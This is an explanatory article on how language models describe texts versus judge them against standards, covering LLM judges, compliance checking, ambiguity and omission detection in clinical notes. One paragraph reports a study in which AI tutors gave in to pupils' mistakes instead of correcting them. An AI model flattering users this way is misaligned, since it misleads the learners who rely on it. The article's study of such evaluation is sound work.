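# Descriptive and normative reasoning in language models: saying what a text contains and judging whether it meets a standard

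## The difference between describing a text and judging it against a standard

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People now use language models to read documents as well as to write them, and their requests fall into two kinds. One is for a description of the text, as when a tenant asks what a lease contains about repairs. The other is for a normative judgment, a verdict on whether the text meets a standard, as when a housing officer asks whether the same lease complies with the local housing code. A standard is a prescribed set of requirements, such as a law, a reporting checklist, a content policy or a marking scheme.

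Suppose the lease contains this clause: "The landlord may enter the flat for repairs after giving twelve hours' notice." Anyone who can read the clause can tell that the landlord must give twelve hours' notice, but nobody can tell whether the clause complies without knowing the code. If the code requires 24 hours' notice in writing, the clause fails because twelve hours is too short and it doesn't mention writing. If the code requires only that landlords give some notice, the clause passes.

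The two tasks are functions with different inputs:

*answer* = D(*text*, *question*)

*verdict* = N(*text*, *standard*, *outside facts*)

Whether a description is correct depends only on the text and ordinary knowledge of the language. A judgment also depends on the standard, and sometimes on facts that neither document contains. For example, if a building code exempts buildings with fewer than four flats, the checker has to find out how many flats the building has. A description can have any content, while a verdict takes one of a few values. The text as a whole gets "complies" or "fails", and perhaps a score, while each requirement gets "met", "failed", "partly met" or "not applicable".

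A question's subject matter does not determine whether answering it is descriptive or normative. "What must the tenant do under this lease?" is a descriptive question even though its answer lists obligations, because the lease alone answers it. Deciding whether a recipe fits a magazine's 200-word limit is a normative judgment, although it doesn't involve morality.

### Which side is at fault

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but a mismatch between list and basket is a different mistake in each case. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The shopper corrects his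 mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective corrects his by changing the list, as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998). Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

A document under review corresponds to the basket, a summary of it to the detective's record, and a standard to the shopper's list. If a lease sets a notice period of twelve hours, a summary that gives it as 24 needs correcting, but if a standard requires 24 hours, the lease itself needs correcting. The sentence "The landlord gives 24 hours' notice" could appear in either the summary or the standard, and its wording does not show which.

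Someone who checks the basket against the shopping list can overlook the butter at the bottom and wrongly announce that it is missing. That announcement, like the detective's record, has to fit the facts. Judging a text therefore allows two separate faults, since the text may fall short of the standard and the verdict may be wrong about whether it does.

Philosophers often trace the distinction between describing and prescribing to David Hume, who complained that writers on morals move from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining the step. Someone judging a text against a standard doesn't have to solve Hume's problem, because whoever set the standard has already supplied the "ought".

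### Whether compliance is just another fact

One objection to that last point is that once somebody has fixed the standard, whether the lease meets it seems to be a factual question like any other. The verdict is true or false, and it describes a relation between two texts. On this view, normative judgment is a kind of description that requires reading the standard as well as the text.

In *The Varieties of Normativity*, the philosopher Derek Baker gives the objection good support. He says that words such as "illegal" and "impolite" assert a relation between what someone is evaluating and a system of rules. He calls this kind of normativity "formal" and finds it in "any standard one can meet or fall short of", from the rules of chess to the Miss America pageant's idea of beauty. People can flout such standards without making any real mistake. Baker contrasts them with "authoritative" requirements,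 of which morality and rationality are the usual candidates, and ignoring those arguably is a mistake. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, examines a similar distinction between "formal" and "robust" normativity, and argues that philosophers switch between related senses of the word without noticing.

Much of the objection is right. Checking a document is a formal matter in Baker's sense. An officer can find that a lease breaks the housing code even if she thinks the code is foolish, and a teacher can find that an essay meets a marking scheme that rewards bad essays. Neither verdict expresses a moral opinion. Verdicts can also be true or false, so researchers can mark a model's verdicts against an answer key.

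Judging a text still requires a standard as an input, while describing it does not. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, notes that the United States Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although biology classifies them as fruits. Similarly, the clause about twelve hours fails one code and passes another with the same wording. The correct description of a text, however, stays the same as long as the text and the question do.

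The code and the lease have different roles even when they are combined into one document, as a defender of the objection could propose and as people roughly do when they paste both into a chatbot. A mismatch counts against the lease, never against the code. A reader who reported the contents of both perfectly would still have to apply the code to the lease to reach a verdict.

How hard it is to judge a text against a standard depends on how the standard is structured. Baker describes the structures that normative systems can have. Some requirements rule things in or out, as the rules of chess do with illegal moves. Others give people considerations to weigh, as pageant judges do before they rank the contestants. Others set a goal that a thing can serve better or worse. An officer can apply a 24-hour rule by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a lease is "clear to an ordinary tenant"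 takes judgment, and two careful officers may disagree about the same lease under the same code.

A program can also reach the right verdict without using the standard. If most leases in a town failed the standard, a program that marked every lease "fails" would usually be correct. Schlangen uses "norm conformance" for behaviour that merely agrees with a norm, and "norm participation" for treating the norm as a reason that people can offer, request and challenge. Schlangen argues that training aims AI systems only at conformance. This argument is about what training rewards and was made with the systems of 2022 in view, and it does not measure what later models can do. It does suggest a practical test, which is to change the standard while keeping the text the same and see whether the verdict changes when it should.

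### How developers train models, and how models act as judges

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program with billions of adjustable numbers predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the true continuation more likely. The resulting base model is good at continuing text. If a user gives it a lease and a question about compliance, it may well produce a second question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

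Post-training teaches the base model to respond to requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with the responses developers want. Developers then typically have people or other models compare responses, and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as answering a mathematics problem correctly.

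Researchers often have too many model answers for people to mark, so they use another language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge. The judge receives the answer and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with a scale. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a paper on generating statements of cultural norms, contains a typical rubric. The judge compares a generated norm with a reference norm and gives a score from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the two have the same core meaning, with the important qualifications intact. A 2 means that the generated norm misses or alters an important condition, actor or exception. The judge must ignore style, fluency and length. This scoring is a normative judgment in the sense defined above, with the answer as the text and the rubric as the standard.

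Researchers test whether a judge can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with a person's, often using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The results vary widely. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.978 on 720 answers. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.52, which counts as moderate agreement.

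The two judges had very different tasks. The one that Bhargava and colleagues used decided which of two candidates came off better in an answer, or whether they came off equal. The other decided whether a loose paraphrase of a philosophical claim matched a reference version. Where a model had split one reference claim into two correct halves, that judge could match neither half, and the answer scored zero. The looser standard in the Bhargava study probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies also used different judges. Kierans and colleagues also found that a model can score higher when it knows part of the standard. When they told models how many premises the reference argument had, Claude Opus 4.5's score on recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

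### Other things called "normative"

Researchers who study language models use "normative" for several activities, and a finding about one may provide very little evidence about another. Here the term refers to applying a prescribed standard to a text, which is easy to confuse with the logic of "must" and "may" and with moral opinion.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) studied the logical sense in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, testing inferences about obligation and permission. If it is obligatory to answer a question, then it is permitted to answer it. If it is not permitted to answer, then it is not obligatory. These two inferences are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other, yet even the best models in the study were often inconsistent on such basic patterns. People also depart from the standard logic for obligations. Under that logic,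 somebody with a duty to post a letter also has a duty to post it or burn it, and few would accept that step in conversation. A housing officer needs some of this logic to handle exemptions. But the test problems contain no document to check, so a model could solve all of them and still misread a lease.

A model's moral opinions, meaning what it favours, are different from its ability to judge a case against a standard. Kierans and colleagues argue that most evaluations of "AI moral reasoning" measure whether a model's outputs match human values, and that far fewer measure whether it can take a principle, pick out the relevant features of a case and derive a verdict. They call confusing the two the "values–norms conflation". The distinction also matters well outside ethics, because a model could share nearly everyone's values and still misapply a short refund policy.

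Some related uses of "normative" are easy to confuse with judging a text against a standard. Bhargava and colleagues gave models two equally qualified candidates for one job interview and asked either who was *likely* to be picked or who *should* be. To answer the second question, which they call "normative", a model must decide what ought to happen without a written standard in the prompt.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) use "normative" to describe behaviour that people endorse, as opposed to behaviour they show. They found that base models predicted human choices in multi-round games better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons. The experiment did not test whether post-training makes models good at applying standards, although the title could suggest this.

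In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) study "normative competence", the ability to work out a group's unwritten rules from whom the group shuts out. They remark that stating the rule would reduce the task to "mere instruction-following". Checking a document against a standard does start from a stated rule, but "mere" may understate the difficulty when that rule is a forty-page code.

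### "Reasonable": one word, two questions

The legal term "reasonable" mixes description and prescription. A grocery shop, for example, must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, which could mean the time most shops take or the time a shop should take. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a Duke University study by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, notes that judges and scholars disagree about which it means. Ordinary speakers seem to blend the two. In an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, which the Duke study builds on, the amounts that people called reasonable tended to fall between what they thought average and what they thought ideal.

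Patel and colleagues put 25 such questions to 26 models, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025, and to 500 people. About half the people gave "reasonable" amounts and half gave "ideal" ones. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tracked human judgment fairly well, but this overstates the agreement on some questions. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. For a clause barring an employee from joining a competitor, the median was 6 months for people and 12 months for models.

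The models' answers also varied less than people's on most questions. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, they almost always answered 24. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards, which in this narrower sense of the word are open-ended requirements such as reasonable care. Patel and colleagues observe that, on the landlord question, the models treated a standard as if it were a rule.

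The study has only other people's opinions in place of an answer key, and it cannot show which meaning of "reasonable" a number reflects. Twenty-four hours may be the most common figure in the text that the models learnt from, in which case they answered the question about what is usual. It may equally be a defensible view of what tenants deserve. For the lease with twelve hours' notice, the choice of meaning could change the verdict even though the wording of the clause and the code stays the same. If the code requires "reasonable notice" and the officer takes that to mean usual notice, the officer needs to compare the lease with other leases. If it means the notice that landlords ought to give, the officer has to consider what a tenant needs and what a landlord can manage.

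## The steps in checking a document against a standard

Checking a document against a standard takes six steps:

1. Find the version of the standard in force, and confirm that it covers the document.
2. Pick out the requirements that apply.
3. Work out what each requirement means.
4. Find the passages that bear on it.
5. Decide whether those passages are enough.
6. Combine the results into one verdict.

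In the strictest and most common case, the last step follows this formula, where *A* is the set of requirements that apply:

*text complies* ⇔ for every requirement *r* in *A*, the text meets *r*

A single failure inside *A* fails the whole text, and requirements outside *A* have no effect.

### An outage report and five requirements

Suppose a web-hosting company's servers go down on 14 March. The company's contract with its customers includes a reporting policy, which applies to any outage longer than thirty minutes. The company publishes this report:

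"Our servers were offline from 09:10 to 11:40 on 14 March. No stored data was lost. We are withholding the cause because some of our systems still have the same security flaw. We are committed to preventing recurrence."

| The policy requires the company to | What the report contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| give the times at which the outage began and ended | 09:10 and 11:40 on 14 March | Met |
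| name an action that will prevent a recurrence, with a deadline | A commitment to preventing recurrence | Failed: no action and no deadline |
| state how many customers lost service | Nothing on this | Failed: missing |
| list the lost data, if the outage destroyed any | A statement that no data was lost | Not applicable |
| explain the cause, unless that would expose an unrepaired security flaw | A statement that the company is withholding the cause because of such a flaw | Excused by the exception |

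Every description in the middle column is accurate, and a summary based on them would contain no mistakes. The report still fails the standard because three requirements apply with no excuse for missing them, and it meets only the one about times. The company could fix the sentence about recurrence by writing "We will patch the remaining servers by 30 April."

The last two verdicts depend on facts outside the report. If the outage destroyed data, the requirement to list lost data applies, and the report fails that too. The exception holds only until the company patches the flaw in its servers, after which it must explain the cause to customers.

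### Finding the version in force

Suppose the company tightened its policy on 1 March, and the older version required only "a commitment to prevent recurrence". The vague sentence would pass under the older version, so a checker with the old copy could do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Organisations often give the model that does the checking a record of which document replaced which. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when such a record has gaps, using 48 pairs of internet technical standards in which the newer document had replaced the older one. LLM judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents and had to determine whether an answer citing the older one was out of date. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

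The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 outdated citations when it had only the texts, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When warned that the record was incomplete, the three larger models caught most of the citations it had made them miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. On this evidence, an incomplete record can be worse than no record, at least when the judge can see both documents.

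Another approach is to filter out documents that have been superseded or apply to a different area before a model reads anything. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this for Chinese government rules. The system stores each document's dates, region and intended applicants as separate fields, and excludes documents that do not fit the question. On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, it scored 97.7 out of 100, against 88.1 for Google's Gemini File Search, a service that answers questions about documents customers upload.

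The 9.6-point gap does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two systems also used different language models, indexes, file processing and answer templates. The researchers also work for the company that sells the winning system. Eight of the Google service's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. Some of its other errors look like failures of scope. For example, when asked for a prefecture's housing targets, it cited 35 documents and gave figures for counties. The test covers only the start of a compliance check, which is finding and reporting the right rule.

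### Choosing the requirements that apply

Some requirements apply to every document, while others depend on what the document contains or on facts about its author. *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually explicit treatment of this distinction. The researchers worked with lawyers to turn the rules on privacy policies in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into 23 criteria. Each criterion has a postcondition, which is something the policy must contain, and many have a precondition that must be met for the criterion to apply.

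Including one item can make another compulsory. If a privacy policy gives consent as its legal basis for using personal data, it must also tell people that they can withdraw it. The two statements may be pages apart. Other preconditions depend on facts that a policy often leaves out, so the lawyers asked for a short questionnaire to be filled in first. If an organisation operates outside Europe, for example, its policy has to name a European representative.

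The program predates today's language models and used simpler machine-learning classifiers to label sentences. On 48 previously unseen privacy policies, it found 300 of 334 violations and raised 23 false alarms. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the structure of the criteria is still useful, and its weakness is still instructive. If a program overlooks the sentence about consent, it never checks for the right to withdraw, so it won't report that the right is missing.

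Amaral and colleagues called a policy that passed "complete" rather than "compliant" because their program checked only whether the required kinds of information were present. A policy stating that a bank keeps personal data for two hundred years would meet the requirement to give a storage period. The program reported a violation when a compulsory item was missing and a warning when the item was present but lacked detail. It left the warnings for a lawyer to assess.

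### Interpreting each requirement

The hosting company's policy requires "an action that will prevent a recurrence". It is unclear whether "We will review our procedures by 30 April" meets this requirement. The sentence gives an action and a deadline, but a review may not prevent a recurrence. The requirement to state how many customers lost service is also unclear, because "customers" could mean accounts or the people who use them.

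*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term, such as "customers" here, has several separate meanings, while a vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear boundaries. A definition can settle an ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but borderline cases often remain.

When a term in a standard has several legitimate readings, a model that must return "met" or "failed" has to pick one, and it usually does so without mentioning that there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify, but a yes or no answer doesn't show that it is a borderline case. People also settle on single readings, but a court that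 does so usually gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal, while a model's reading may go unnoticed through thousands of verdicts.

One remedy is to get judges to interpret the rules the same way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave a panel of judge models the same rules and 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The judges often disagreed about whether a response complied. Rewriting the rules that caused disagreement, as a government agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a broad law, made the verdicts significantly more consistent. So did telling the judges which method of interpretation to follow.

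Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise. They point out that judges in the same experiments disagreed on 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity, a question on which reasonable people also disagree. If every model gave the same answer, that answer would still reflect a choice, but the choice would be harder to see.

Which side is right depends largely on who can change the standard. The hosting company can rewrite its own policy to say that a review does not count as an action, and it should, because customers and staff would then know what the policy requires. Someone checking a document against a statute has no authority to rewrite it, and a panel of models that all adopt one reading may all differ from the courts. In either case, it helps to find unclear requirements early. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) does this with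 concrete cases, treating a policy as ambiguous to the extent that people with different viewpoints would disagree about whether particular actions comply. Testing the hosting company's policy on the "review our procedures" sentence would expose the problem before anyone relied on the policy.

### Finding evidence and judging whether it is enough

After settling what a requirement means, the checker looks for passages that address it. This takes seconds in a four-sentence outage report. It is much harder in company sustainability reports in the European Union, because the reporting standards contain roughly 1,700 requirements and each company has to work out which apply to it.

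*SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that auditors at PwC Germany use to check reports against a standard. A language model first sorts the report's passages by topic. For each requirement, a model then selects the relevant passages on the same topic and proposes a verdict of "Fulfilled", "Partially Fulfilled" or "Not Fulfilled". The auditor can reject passages or add others, and the tool recalculates the verdict after each change.

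On two expert-annotated reports, SARA found about 71% of the relevant passages, averaged over requirements, and about 49% of the passages it proposed were relevant. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 50.6 out of 100. Giving the model the whole report for every requirement scored slightly lower, at 47.5, and cost about six times as much. The experts had not marked which requirements the reports fulfilled, so Hillebrand and colleagues could not measure whether the verdicts were right. Deciding that a long report contains nothing relevant is even harder than finding relevant passages. A passage that the tool misses can easily become a false "Not Fulfilled", which is a good reason to have an auditor look at the matches first.

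A passage can be on the right subject and still not be enough, as "We are committed to preventing recurrence" shows. The largest collection of examples comes from Australia, where a 2018 law requires big companies to publish yearly statements on what they do about modern slavery. Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *AIMS.AU*, broke the law's seven mandatory criteria into eleven questions, and had people label the sentences of 5,731 statements as relevant or irrelevant to each. To guide the labelling they wrote contrasting examples. On whether the board had approved the statement, these included:

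- **Relevant:** a sentence naming the board as the principal governing body and giving the date on which it approved the statement.
- **Ambiguous:** "The ethics board approved the publication of this statement."
- **Vague:** "Approval was received for this statement."
- **Distracting:** "Our code of conduct was approved by the board."

The last sentence contains nearly every word someone would search for to find board approval, but it concerns a different document. Even trained annotators found such distinctions difficult on some questions. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.74 but fell to 0.58 for sentences about reducing risk.

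The models that Bora and colleagues tested are now old. With instructions but no training on the task, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.44 (out of 1) when it was given each sentence alone, and 0.60 when it was also given the surrounding words. Llama 3.2, a far smaller model, reached 0.72 after training on the labelled sentences. Annotators marked both past actions and future plans as relevant, so a relevant sentence does not establish that a company did what the law required in a given year. The distinction matters because an earlier review of 92 companies' statements, which the researchers cite, found that companies had not kept more than half of their promises about future action.

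The follow-up study, *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), moved closer to judging against written rules by giving models a few "key rules" for each criterion. Under the rules for approval, only the principal governing body can approve, the approval must be direct, and "vague terms aren't enough". A small model had to write out its reasons before answering yes or no. Training rewarded it for the right format, the right answer, and reasons that a second model judged faithful to the rules.

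The trained model reached an average F1 of 0.639 over nine criteria, against 0.617 for GPT-4o with a few worked examples. A version trained without the reward for faithful reasons reached 0.559. Xu and colleagues credit the reward with the improvement, but the weaker version trained for 2,000 steps and the better one for up to 5,000 more, which may explain some of the difference. The Llama model from the earlier study, trained only to label sentences, scored higher than the newer model on eight of the nine criteria, although the two set-ups may not match exactly. The newer method's main advantage is therefore probably that it gives auditors reasons they can check. Five volunteers, none an expert in the field, preferred its explanations to GPT-4o's in 74% of their votes.

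One of the model's errors shows how much still depends on interpretation. According to one statement, the boards of all three companies it covered had approved it. The model answered yes, but the answer in the key was no. The rules accept approval "from each board", so a careful reader could defend the model's answer.

### Combining the results

Under the formula at the start of this section, a report that meets 24 of 25 applicable requirements fails, however well it meets the 24. Some standards use a weighted average instead, which would give that report 96% with equal weights. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a chatbot monitoring system that calculates a weighted score but also excludes any model that falls below a set minimum on any one criterion. This stops a high score for clarity from making up for a breach of privacy.

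When every requirement counts, small errors add up quickly. Suppose a model judges each of 25 requirements correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 25 right is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. To get all 25 right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each.

These errors change the verdict far more often for sound documents than for defective ones. If a document meets all 25 requirements, one mistaken "failed" is enough to reject it, so the model wrongly rejects about 40% of sound documents. If a document has exactly one defect, the model wrongly passes it only by missing that defect and getting the other 24 requirements right, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98²⁴, or about 1%. A model that overlooks defects more often than it invents them would wrongly reject fewer sound documents and wrongly pass more defective ones.

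Real errors are seldom independent. For example, a checker who uses an outdated standard may get ten requirements wrong at once. In the extreme case where errors always occur together, a model that is 98% accurate on each requirement would get all 25 right 98% of the time. A model's accuracy on whole documents therefore has to be measured directly, because it cannot be calculated from its accuracy on single requirements.

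### Disagreement among judges as a signal

If several models judge the same text, their disagreements may show where a requirement is unclear. Dussert proposes sending such cases to a person. Each judge *j* in a panel of *n* gives the text a score *S*ⱼ, and the system calculates the variance around the panel's average score *S̄*:

*variance* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*S*ⱼ − *S̄*)²

If the variance reaches a chosen threshold, the system flags the text for human review. Suppose three judges assess the sentence about preventing recurrence, and one scores it 1 while the others score it 0. The average is 0.33 and the variance is about 0.22. With a majority vote, the system would record "failed" and lose the information that one judge had read the requirement differently.

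The formula works better on single requirements than on the overall scores Dussert wrote it for. If one judge passes the report on its times and fails it on customer numbers, and another does the reverse, their overall scores can be identical, which makes the variance zero. The proposal also needs several judges for each requirement, but Dussert's system normally assigns each criterion to one judge.

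Dussert leaves testing whether variance identifies unclear cases to later work. The four small models in the study agreed with the answer key on only 51.5% to 69.1% of yes-or-no questions, and judges that weak will often disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a variation in which a single model judges the same case under several paraphrases of a policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, since their wording may need to change.

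Majority voting is cheaper and can work well when the errors are random. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the F1 score of a vote among three models was within 1.8 points of a single trained human reviewer's in one policy area and within 0.6 points in another. But a vote doesn't show whether the outvoted answer is a mistake or a second legitimate reading.

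The best evidence for reviewing disagreements comes from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors. Two LLM judges checked whether tutors had given in to pupils' mistakes instead of correcting them. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given in to the pupil in 520 of them. Disagreement was thus a strong sign of a bad answer, though not necessarily of an unclear standard. The researchers also reviewed a random sample of 100 cases on which the judges agreed, and overturned 10 in which both had passed the tutor. A team that has people review only the disagreements would miss such errors, so it also needs to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

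## Noticing what is missing

Someone who verifies every sentence in the hosting company's report will still not find that the customer count is missing. If the report had put the end of the outage at 10:40 instead of 11:40, a checker could catch the error by comparing that time with the server logs, but with an omission there is no statement to compare. To find the omission, the checker needs a list of what the report should contain and has to look for each item.

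A false or altered statement is an error of commission, and the absence of something required is an error of omission. Language models are much better at finding errors of commission. A better model might close part of that gap, but part of it comes from the task itself and affects any checker who doesn't have a list of what is required.

### Deleted lines in poems, numbers and code

The simplest way to test whether a model notices missing text is to give it the complete original for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from each text, showed models both versions, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases came from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions line by line.

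Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the best of the 14 models, averaged an F1 of 71.2 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6. Both did well on numbers (95.4 and 96.0) and badly on pull requests (30.9 and 40.0). Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that consecutive missing lines are easier to copy out than the same lines scattered through a text.

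For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and code, and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The same three had scored 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 on missing lines of poetry, and the researchers reported an average drop of 56.9% across poems and code. The choice of material probably explains some of the difference, since a line from Harry Potter is easy to spot in a pull request.

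Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, which current language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Each word or word fragment has a "key", a set of numbers that works roughly like a label. When the model processes a word, it compares that word's "query", another set of numbers, with the keys of other words and draws information mainly from the words whose keys match. A deleted line has no keys in the edited version, so queries have nothing to match there.

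To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a person comparing two long poems just as much. The deleted line also still has an attention key in the original version. A model could find it by checking whether each line of the original appears in the copy. Reasoning models may do something similar, since their reasoning was often several times as long as the text.

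These scores date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, doesn't show whether they do, because it also covers 14 models and gives the same top score of 71.2. Fu and colleagues warn that solving their benchmark would not show that a model can notice missing content, such as a reason or piece of evidence, without an original to compare against.

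### Missing facts in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in these notes. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges can detect omissions.

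The researchers first needed notes that definitely lacked a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians were a poor starting point, since all 98 that the researchers audited differed materially from their transcripts. The researchers therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match them, and made a copy with a single error. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in 202. Facts were hard to remove completely because clinical notes repeat them. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by a panel of models.

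Fox and colleagues then built eight judges by combining three choices:

- The judge checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, or it also checked that nothing important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, shows how often a judge ranks the flawed note below the sound one:

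*paired discrimination* = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(both score the same)

A perfect judge would score 1, and guessing at random would score 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of them were told to check only what was in the note, which makes the lowest omission scores less surprising. The other four, which also had to look for missing information, are a fairer test, and they scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on omissions.

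### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

In real use, a judge sees a single note, with no sound copy to compare it with, and has to decide whether to flag it. Most of the changes that Fox and colleagues tried only made the judge flag more notes or fewer notes overall, whether or not the notes had omissions. Telling a yes-or-no judge to look for missing information as well raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of sound notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score lowered both rates, and asking eight times instead of once improved paired discrimination only slightly.

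They also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best new prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination for the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower for notes not used in the search.

One change of wording did help. When the researchers instructed a judge from their own company's product to report clinically significant omissions, detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. They still count this as a failure because they consider any false-alarm rate above 10% too high for practical use. That limit is reasonable for a busy clinic, but the instruction made the judge better at distinguishing notes with such omissions from notes without them, as well as more likely to flag notes.

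### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Two methods worked better, and both replace "Is anything missing?" with a series of smaller questions. One is a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
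4. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other method lists and checks in a single prompt, which GEPA had written during an earlier search. The prompt performed poorly in that search because the judge had no room to reason and could not follow its instructions. With reasoning switched on, the judge gave most sound notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag anything lower.

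The table compares the two methods with three of the eight simple judges. Its first two columns of figures give paired discrimination, and the last two give the share of notes each method flagged.

| Method | Commissions | Omissions | Notes with an omission | Sound notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only what is there; yes or no; asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for gaps; yes or no; asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
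| Also looks for gaps; score; asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms and names the missing fact, so a doctor can check a flag without rereading the whole transcript. The pipeline is poor at finding commissions, because an invented symptom doesn't make any listed fact absent. It needs a separate judge for false statements.

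How the program combines the verdicts also matters. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Sound notes had 95.3% of their facts present on average, and notes with an omission had 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, Fox and colleagues compared two ways of combining the same verdicts, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6%.

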